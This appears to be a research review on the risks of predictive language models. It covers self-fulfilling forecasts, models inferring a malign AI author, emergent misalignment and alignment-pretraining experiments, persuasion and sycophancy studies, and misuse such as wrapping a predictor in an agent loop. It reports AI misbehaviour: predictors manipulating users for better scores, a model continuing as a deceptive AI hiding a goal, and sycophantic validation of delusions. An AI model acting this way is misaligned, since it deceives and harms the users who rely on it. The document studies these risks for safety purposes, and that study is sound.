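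With a language model, the user would have to state in the prompt that people ignore the model's output. People seldom ignore a powerful predictor, so this condition is improbable, and improbable conditions make a malign author more likely. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that people commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator gives a certain result. The user can then condition on that result, which makes it less strange that the output was ignored, but the model may still treat tampering with the generator as a plausible explanation. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the user probably has to describe a world with no powerful AI at all, which is a stricter demand than excluding malign AI.

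*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) supports asking the model for a prediction as if someone had deleted its output immediately, but notes another difficulty: if that premise contradicts the model's training data outright, the probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid. As a precaution, the paper proposes having a second copy of the system judge whether showing people the first copy's answer would cause harm.

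Heitzig prefers to ask about the real world and have the system report a range, using a rule fixed in advance. In simple cases, the range runs from the probability if no answer is given to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach from there. Another version covers every fixed point, which for the start-up gives a range of 10% to 90%. Under Heitzig's assumptions about how the founder reacts to such a vague answer, her real chance is then about 41%, so the range is correct but of little use to an investor.

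### Predicting only the past

Asking only about the past should help because a forecast can't change what has already happened. This restriction also makes a malign author less likely, but it rules out questions such as next year's share price.

The protection depends on the model placing itself correctly in time. If it treats the past period as its own present, its predictions might still take its influence into account. A model that is uncertain how long its development took may also predict its own presence in a period before it existed. Hubinger and colleagues add that even if the model is absent from the predicted period, similar models may be present. If the model predicts that they will answer as it does, their answers recreate the self-fulfilling loop. Some predictions would be self-fulfilling only in the imagined past, which might be acceptable, but others could also be self-fulfilling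 in the real world.

### Making two predictors compete

A forecast affects events through what its readers do about it. A reader could therefore ask for a separate forecast for each possible response, such as selling shares or keeping them, and choose the one with the best predicted outcome. However, only the forecast for the chosen response can be checked against what happens.

Hudson illustrates this with two actions. The first has a 50% chance of a good result and the second has a 25% chance. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. If it gives the true probabilities, the user takes the first action and the expected score is log 0.5, or about −0.69. If it gives the first action only a 20% chance, the user takes the second, and the expected score rises to about −0.56. No one discovers that the forecast was false, because the user never takes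 the first action. In intensive care, the predictor scores best by forecasting a 90% risk of death without extra care and an even higher risk with it, so the hospital withholds the care.

Hudson's remedy is a joint scoring rule in which two predictors answer the same question and each receives its own score minus the other's. If one steers the user towards an easily predicted action, the prediction becomes easier for both, so the gain cancels out. A predictor can score above zero only by being more accurate than the other about the action the user takes. When the two disagree about an action, the user uses the more favorable forecast. Hudson proves that if both predictors know the true probabilities, the user takes the best action in every equilibrium (a state in which neither predictor could improve its score by changing only its own answer).

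Hudson tested the rule in a toy environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialized neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated user with random preferences tended to choose whichever action looked best from the forecasts. Hudson deliberately rewarded manipulation during training by adjusting the predictor according to both how accurate its forecasts were and how they changed the user's choice.

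The first experiment compared ordinary scoring with two forms of competition. In one, the predictor competed against an identical copy of itself. In the other, randomly switching off parts of the network produced two slightly different forecasts, which competed with each other. Ordinary scoring gave the most accurate forecasts for the actions the user took, because the predictor had learned to push the user towards actions whose outcomes were easy to predict. Under ordinary scoring, accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's benefit levelled off. With either form of competition, accuracy across all actions and the user's benefit both kept rising.

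The second experiment started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate. Having a predictor compete against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the reward for influencing the user. Competition between two differing forecasts removed the manipulation faster and more completely than either, and left the user better off. Only its advantage over removing the reward was statistically significant. Changing the scoring formula, using more than two predictors or training on historical data first made no major difference.

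This is good evidence that the mechanism works where its assumptions hold. The proof requires both predictors to have the same information. If one can forecast the result of some action better than its rival, it may gain by steering the user toward that action. The user also has to describe the actions in enough detail. In Hudson's example, if a diner compares restaurants without saying what they would order, the forecast can influence what they order. Hudson shows that a user can search even a very long list of detailed actions with few comparisons. But a developer has to build in the competition deliberately, because Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only competitive ones produce the incentive for honesty.

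The theory also assumes a single user who decides what to do. A hospital that sets its own rules for extra care nearly fits this assumption, but a bank's depositors don't, because each can choose only whether to withdraw their own money.

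## Do today's models and their users show these effects?

For a predicted author to do harm, a model has to infer who is probably writing, write as that author would, and sway the reader. Researchers have tested much of this on current models, but in separate experiments. Some test which authors models infer, including hostile ones. Others measure how much a model's writing persuades ordinary people, usually when the model is instructed to persuade them.

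### Inferring an author from the text

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. A model that infers the persona can better predict the rest of the text, so training on prediction should encourage this inference. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes a base model as a mixture of possible speakers. A long life story in the prompt can narrow the mixture to roughly one speaker.

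In an early example, Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "The future of AI", and it wrote a bland article about jobs and misuse. When they added "This article was written by", it continued with "an AI writer". They took this as a sign that, by the end of its own text, the model put the most probability on an AI author. When they prompted for the author right after the title, it gave the name Sophia. This is weak evidence, because GPT-3.5 had already received some training as an assistant, which may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI, and the same prompt later produced different text.

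### What bad answers imply about their author

Stronger evidence comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security hole. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then behaved in toxic ways on general questions unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational.

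The educational version is the most informative, because the code was still insecure but no longer suggested that its author meant harm. In Marks and colleagues' explanation of emergent misalignment, training on an answer gives more weight to the kinds of character who would have written it, and someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious. If the user asks for insecure code, the same answer is evidence only that its author follows instructions. Inferring a battery report's likely source from its title page is the same kind of backward inference.

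Other teams have reproduced the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. According to Marks and colleagues, the same team also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. The model behaved worse when the team strengthened this pattern and better when they suppressed it. This suggests that fine-tuning brought out a type of character the model had already learned from the text it was originally trained on.

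In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models on insecure code, and matching versions on secure code. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Training on insecure code lowered the alignment scores of all four.

The inferred author doesn't have to be hostile. In a follow-up, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds, which were neither harmful nor political. According to Marks and colleagues, the model then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were writing in the nineteenth century. The model seems to have inferred from the bird names when its author lived, and then applied that to an unrelated question. A prompt could have a similar effect if its wording suggests a time or a type of writer that the user never considered.

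A model can even take on traits from characters in fiction. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about humans. The stories contained no direct evidence about what an AI assistant is like, but the characters' traits and behaviors could still transfer to the assistant. In one pattern in the stories, friendly, helpful characters talked about crows in response to a certain trigger.

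In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment from narrow fine-tuning is broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict which questions would get bad answers from the model's internal activity on each question before the fine-tuning, so much of the effect depends on what the model had already learned. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports an objection from Minder and colleagues that narrow training sets are an unrealistic stand-in for full training. They recommend mixing in benign data.

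Training on benign data may not remove the problem, however. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers made GPT-4o misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code, then fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. On the standard test, the model's misaligned answers fell almost to zero. But when the researchers added instructions that resembled the original coding task, substantial misalignment returned on two of the eight questions. A developer could therefore test such a model, find nothing wrong and release it. A user who happened to phrase a request like a programming task could then get misaligned answers that other users of the same model don't.

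Together, these experiments are good evidence that models infer a character from text and continue as that character, even when it is hostile. They don't show that an innocent question about the future makes a model predict a malign AI. In the misalignment studies, the researchers had to train the model on bad answers first, and the resulting character was more like a nasty person than a superintelligence pursuing a plan.

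### What models learn from text about AI

To predict what an AI author would write, a model needs some expectation of how AIs behave, and much of that expectation comes from what people have written about AIs. Marks and colleagues describe another experiment, in which researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

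Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about misbehaving AI has a similar effect. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI from that text. For the third, they supplemented the ordinary text with synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations. The fourth had the same mix, except that the AIs in the synthetic documents behaved well. The documents ranged from news articles to science fiction.

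The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the assistant designs its successor and must either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

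| Text about AI in the training data | Questions covered by the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second column of figures is the better evidence, because the added documents couldn't have supplied the answers. It shows a large benefit from stories of good AI, a smaller one from removing the discussion altogether, and no harm from adding more stories of bad AI, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains plenty of them.

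Tice and colleagues call the harmful effect self-fulfilling misalignment. It resembles a self-fulfilling prediction, but the prediction comes true through training rather than because people act on it.

Training the models further as assistants reduced the differences between them but did not eliminate them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with added stories of good AI. The model with added stories of bad AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to remove in later training.

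One worry about the proposal to remove whatever makes a malign AI seem likely was that the model would have less information about the world. At this scale the filtered model did only slightly worse, averaging 48% on seven tests of general ability, compared with 49% for the unfiltered one. But the models were far less capable than the best available, the researchers trained only one of each kind, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in the world. The results show that text about AI affects how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave, but they don't show what such a model would predict if asked for a document from an advanced AI that doesn't exist yet.

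Marks and colleagues asked a much larger model, Claude Opus 4, what makes it different from other AI assistants. They wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", reasoned about how to keep this hidden, and gave the user a harmless answer. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's training had produced this goal. The model probably took it from stories about dangerous AI. The sample shows a model continuing as a deceptive AI, though a clichéd one, once a prompt implies it, but the researchers supplied that implication themselves.

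### Are assistants still predictors?

Developers often train assistants with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. If this training makes the assistants something other than predictors, the argument about predicted authors may apply mainly to base models.

Marks and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences as an assistant affected its prediction of a coin flip, which the assistant doesn't control. They gave the model an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose the assistant's next task. Heads meant a question about dice, and tails meant writing a program to work out how to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In many versions of the test, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave the two sides about equal probability, which is correct for a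 fair coin.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refuses to continue a document that begins as instructions for making a biological weapon, even without any sign of a conversation with an assistant. Researchers have also found internal features that exist only after assistant training, although in one study they made up less than 1% of all features. Marks and colleagues conclude that these assistants are not pure predictors. But they don't think the evidence shows a separate agent behind the assistant, since the assistant's traits might carry over into everything the model writes.

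Training a base model to be an assistant could make careless questions less dangerous. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* argues that this training removes much of the model's flexibility to take on a personality that fits the context. A model that always answers as the same helpful character is less likely to imitate the most likely author of the requested page, who may be malign. However, Bengio and colleagues point out that training on human ratings rewards outputs for their effect on the people who rate them. This creates pressure to steer readers, which a pure predictor wouldn't have. An assistant may therefore be more inclined to tell people what they want to hear, even if it is safer in other respects.

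But much of the original predictor remains. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. They expect that much more later training could make it less accurate to describe models as predictors, but they hadn't noticed this happening in 2025, when developers scaled up such training substantially.

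The biggest gap in the evidence is that no experiment has shown a model relaying a message from a superintelligence it has predicted. To show this, researchers would have to start with an innocent but improbable request, then demonstrate that the model gave most weight to a malign AI as the author and that the answer contained something to serve that AI's ends. This would be hard because a deliberate deception in a research report can look just like an ordinary mistake. For now, the claim that a model could relay such a message rests on the theoretical argument and on the weaker finding that models write as hostile characters when the context implies them.

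### How far a conversation can change someone's mind

A manipulative output also has to influence its reader. Most of the evidence on this concerns persuasion, which is not quite the same as manipulation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process by deceiving them. The difference gives readers little protection if they can't tell good reasons from false ones.

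*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI also moved views 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

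The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. It lost its advantage only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Without those limits, it averaged 294 words per reply, against the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits.

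The total number of claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also almost unable to detect falsehoods. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had lied was only 0.05. These results are the study's most relevant to forged research. They support the idea that a manipulative output only has to mislead its reader, and suggest that a long, detailed document could do so even if many of its claims were wrong.

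The AI affected behavior as well as opinions. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effects faded, however. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

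In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

In all these studies, the researchers wanted the model to persuade. A predictor has no such aim, but *Just the Facts* (2026) suggests that this may make little difference. In its experiment, people discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI. When the researchers removed the instruction to persuade and had the AI provide only relevant facts and counterarguments, belief in the theory still fell by 11.6 points, about as much as with the instruction. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken the effect either. An AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument reduced belief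 much less. So the effect came mostly from the content, and a predictor could pass on someone else's persuasive content without having any goal of its own.

In that experiment, the content corrected a false belief. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether models can promote conspiracy theories. In the study, 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it and was allowed to lie. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Participants rated the models that promoted a conspiracy theory as more informative and collaborative than those that argued against one. But later corrections reversed the increase in belief, and telling the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced it. GPT-5.2 almost always refused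 to promote the theories.

That is encouraging for ordinary falsehoods, which someone knows how to correct. But if a model has predicted a malign author's research report, there may be nobody who can correct it. Telling the model to be accurate might not help either, because it could be accurately predicting a false document.

### Covert persuasion in everyday use

People in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation, often a long one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive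 conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the persuasive power models show in studies hasn't appeared outside them, even though political campaigns and intelligence agencies everywhere have access to the models.

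This experiment is the best evidence that a hidden agenda in a widely used model would not easily sway its users, but it is weaker evidence about the danger of asking a predictive model careless questions. The covert chatbot had to wait for its users to mention an economic policy, on which they already had a view. Someone who asks for a research plan or a forecast has chosen the topic, wants the answer and may intend to act on it straight away. That person is more like a participant in the open conversation, and a single answer could be enough to sway them. The experiment also used messages that today's chatbots could write, so we can't infer from it how well people would resist a much more capable model.

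### Flattery and distorted beliefs

Models can also mislead people without anyone instructing them to. One common way is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. Bengio and colleagues warn that it can harm psychologically vulnerable people by validating dangerous beliefs or plans.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such harm in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two authors are at the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto.

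The researchers looked for reality distortion, where a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, and for cases where users handed moral judgments or important personal decisions to the AI. They had Claude models screen and rate the conversations, and checked the ratings against human ones. They left out users who showed malicious intent, so the results mostly concern people who meant no harm.

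Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe potential for each of the other two kinds of harm was rarer, but appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development.

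These figures measure what a conversation could do to someone. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% they found signs of actions the user's own values didn't support. Some users sent messages Claude had drafted for them and later regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never return to the conversation to say so. But without a comparison group, the study can't show how many of these people would have reached the same beliefs anyway.

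The most common cause of reality distortion was sycophantic validation, followed by false precision about things nobody could know. Fabrication was less common. In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them, and the users built further claims on each confirmation. This feedback loop strengthens a belief without making it true, whereas a forecast of a bank run can help cause one.

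The study shows that careless or vulnerable users can come to harm through ordinary conversations, even without a malign AI. It doesn't test whether the model was imitating an inferred author. Training on approval is another plausible cause, because users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm positively more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that developers could use to score answers during training. It had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the response with more potential for harm.

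## Who misuses a predictive model, and why does one team's care not prevent it?

Most people who would misuse a powerful predictor probably mean no harm. Misuse includes asking a question that endangers the person who asks it, and people can do that out of curiosity or haste, or because they want to build something useful. A few people will use the model to hurt others.

### The curious colleague and the hurried competitor

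The curious colleague already has access and may know how to ask a careful question. Suppose an engineer spends the day asking about next month's research, naming a laboratory and a date each time, and before going home asks the model for their own obituary. This request has the same faults as the question about great-grandchildren. The engineer would never have put it in the team's research plan, but didn't think of it as research.

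A competitor at another organization may have an equally good model and a deadline to meet. For example, a firm that has fallen three months behind might ask its model for the paper that will win next year's prize for training methods. An AI is a likely author of that paper, because a prize-winning result is improbable and AI systems already help with this kind of research.

Hubinger and colleagues expect people who want more capable AI to adopt predictive models as readily as safety researchers do, and they expect this to shorten the time until someone builds much more powerful systems. That would make careful teams' questions more dangerous too. In the earlier illustration, a malign AI had a 2% chance of appearing in any given year, so a model asked to predict three years ahead had a 6% chance of predicting a world that contains one. If competitors raise the yearly chance to 10%, the chance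 for the same question rises to 27%.

Teams can also drive each other to greater haste. The rule in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* allows a team to ask more improbable questions the worse its other prospects are. A rival that expects this will rate its own prospects lower and accept more risk in turn, even though both teams may be applying the rule correctly.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

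The builder is a user who wants a system that acts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways of affecting the world. The paper proposes an AI that has the intelligence but only estimates probabilities. It warns that a user could turn even this system into an agent, perhaps without intending to. Ordinary software can supply the missing goals and ways of affecting the world.

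Suppose the builder owns an online shop. A program writes a page about a skilled manager who wants to raise the shop's profits, and asks the model what the manager does next. The model predicts that the manager cuts the price of a kettle, so the program cuts the price. A day later, the program adds the new sales figures to the page and asks again. In symbols, with *g* for the goal, *h* for the history on the page, *a* for the predicted action and *o* for what the program observes afterwards:

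aₜ ~ P(action | g, hₜ), and then hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

People can use a predictive model as an agent even though it doesn't change or keep any memory between questions. The prompt holds the goal and the record of what has happened, which together serve as the agent's memory. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, people can use even a base model this way, because its output is a sample of what a human with that goal would presumably have written.

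How dangerous the loop is depends partly on whom the model predicts. If the page describes an ordinary shop manager, most of the actions should be ordinary too, like buying paperclips at a shop. But the builder may prefer to describe the most successful manager in the country. Even without that, the history could have a similar effect. After two hundred days of record profits, an AI becomes a more plausible manager than a human, just as it became the more plausible player of a superb game of chess. The builder never asks a single wildly improbable question, because the improbability builds up in the record. (This is a deduction from the chess argument, not an experimental result.)

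Hubinger and colleagues also mention that a developer could train a system to take whichever actions lead to predicted futures that a predicted human approves of. They think this might be enough to produce a very powerful AI without any further research. But the predicted human can judge only what the camera shows. If the system compares thousands of plans for protecting the diamond, it may choose the one that puts a screen in front of the vault.

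The builder is the least hypothetical of these users. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by 2025 the leading AI companies were already focusing on systems that plan and act by themselves. These agents have had much further training, so they are more than predictors run in a loop. But anyone who can write a short program can build such a loop, and most people who do will only want to save themselves work.

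### Drawing weapons from imagined worlds

A malicious user wants an answer that is accurate and harmful. Hubinger and colleagues worry that someone could condition a model on a world where a global war stopped advanced AI development, then read that world's weapon designs. They think this would especially appeal to governments, which might justify it as a way to stop others from doing the same. A terrorist group could ask about a world where a pandemic stopped AI development, then try to make the pathogen.

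A malicious user might condition a predictive model as carefully as a safety team would, and for the same reason, to get the work of competent human authors and not of a malign AI. Choosing a trustworthy source protects the user from deception, but it does not protect the people the user intends to harm.

The method's limits also apply to malicious users. If they ask for a weapon far beyond anything people could have designed, the most likely author is again an AI, and the design may serve the AI's ends instead of theirs. That is little comfort, since the weapons people could design are dangerous enough. Besides weapons, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* mentions propaganda tailored to influence elections or stir up unrest.

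### What beginners managed in a laboratory

Trials of AI assistance test whether a chatbot helps beginners do difficult laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report that most earlier studies had people plan the work on paper, and that the few hands-on ones had ten participants or fewer. They ran a much larger trial.

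In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks working without guidance in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests. The tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and involved a virus that gene therapies use as a carrier.

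The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did so.

Other measures favored the models slightly. Cells were grown successfully by 68.8% of the people with models and 55.3% of those without, and the people with models succeeded about six days sooner. They also had more people complete the step at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have given no benefit.

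The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. People with and without the models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, those with the models came to think less of them, while those without grew more convinced that the models would have helped.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of people to finish without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. But the participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, so the results can't show that any of them could make a virus unaided. The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived in its last weeks,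 and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case for the most advanced models.

This slightly eases the worry about imagined worlds where amateurs are concerned, because a better design wouldn't have given these beginners steadier hands or a trained eye for unhealthy cells. It hardly eases the worry about governments, which have laboratories and experienced staff. Experts can also recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question. Biologists, at least, now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialized tools like AlphaFold, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI.

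Attacks on software don't require laboratory skills. Bogaart and colleagues also describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It did this by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. This is much stronger evidence of practical danger than anything in the biology trial, although the model was acting as an agent, not forecasting another world.

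### Why rivals copy the model and not the questions

Even if the leading developer avoids all of these mistakes, its rivals will still want an equally good model. Training one is expensive, so copying a method that has already worked is less risky than spending the same money on an untried one. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect that if the leader succeeds with a predictive model, others will build them too.

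Today's leading developers resemble each other in this respect. Anthropic and OpenAI both start by training a predictor, and both have published records of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training (lower is better). Anthropic's record appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) in December 2026, a month after OpenAI's. Both records show the loss falling over time.

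Developers also act as if their methods were worth copying. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing it as confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Such secrecy may slow rivals, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that merely knowing a capability is possible makes another group much more likely to achieve it.

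A firm has less financial reason to stick to the leader's careful questions than to the proven training method, because trying a new question costs almost nothing. If a training run costs $100 million and a question costs ten cents, a firm risks $100 million by changing the training method but appears to risk only ten cents by changing the question. That price doesn't include the possible harm, much of which may fall on other people.

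Rivals also learn more from experience about how to train a model than about how to question it. A poor training method produces a visibly worse model, but a careless question may produce an answer that looks better than the answer to a careful question, because a malign author would want it to look good. The careful team's answers are modest on purpose, so a rival that compared the two might conclude that the team was wasting its time.

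### How long a leader stays ahead

If a careful leader could stay years ahead, its rivals' habits would matter less. Anyone with enough computing power can run open-weight models, so the time these models take to catch up gives a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) pairs each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to match its score on a general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. Britain's AI Security Institute and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, estimate the gap in cybersecurity.

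| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability, on its release in November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | The same model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, general ability, on its release in December 2026 | 175 days |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed, September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
| AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
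| Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Most of these figures fall between two and seven months. It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. The AI Security Institute measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity through most of 2025, and its newer figure is smaller. Raschka's general measure shows no obvious trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, about the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release.

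The true lead may be longer than these figures suggest, because developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. An open model's lag is also smallest on the day it is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind to 93 simply because 29 days passed. The scores also reflect everything a developer does to a model, including training after the predictive stage. Pretraining loss would measure the predictor itself better, but as Kaplan notes, developers rarely publish it.

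The leading companies may have no lead over one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index in October 2026. A company in that position can't assume it has a lead of even a few months. A team that did have a 64-day lead would use up nearly all of it if it took two months to agree on its first serious question.

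Followers also benefit as training gets cheaper. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then estimated how much less computing it takes each year to reach a given point on the scale. Their formula is

C = k log F + b

where *C* is capability, *F* is the amount of computing used in training, *k* is the gain from more computing and *b* is the quality of the training method. They estimated *k* at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes that shared a training method. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

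At that rate, and with no change in hardware prices, a $100 million training run would cost about $17 million a year later and under $3 million after two years. A group with a tenth of the leader's budget could reach the leader's present level in about 15 months. The rate is very uncertain, however. Ho and colleagues got central estimates of four-, five- and twentyfold a year, depending on which family of models they used to estimate *k*, and the full range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold. The leader benefits from better methods too, so cheaper training doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. But each year more people can afford to reach any given level of capability, including any that is dangerous in careless hands.

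Chips are distributed less evenly than methods. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Yet the best open-weight model on Raschka's list is Chinese, and the best American one is about three months behind it. A shortage of chips evidently hasn't left Chinese developers far behind the leading ones.

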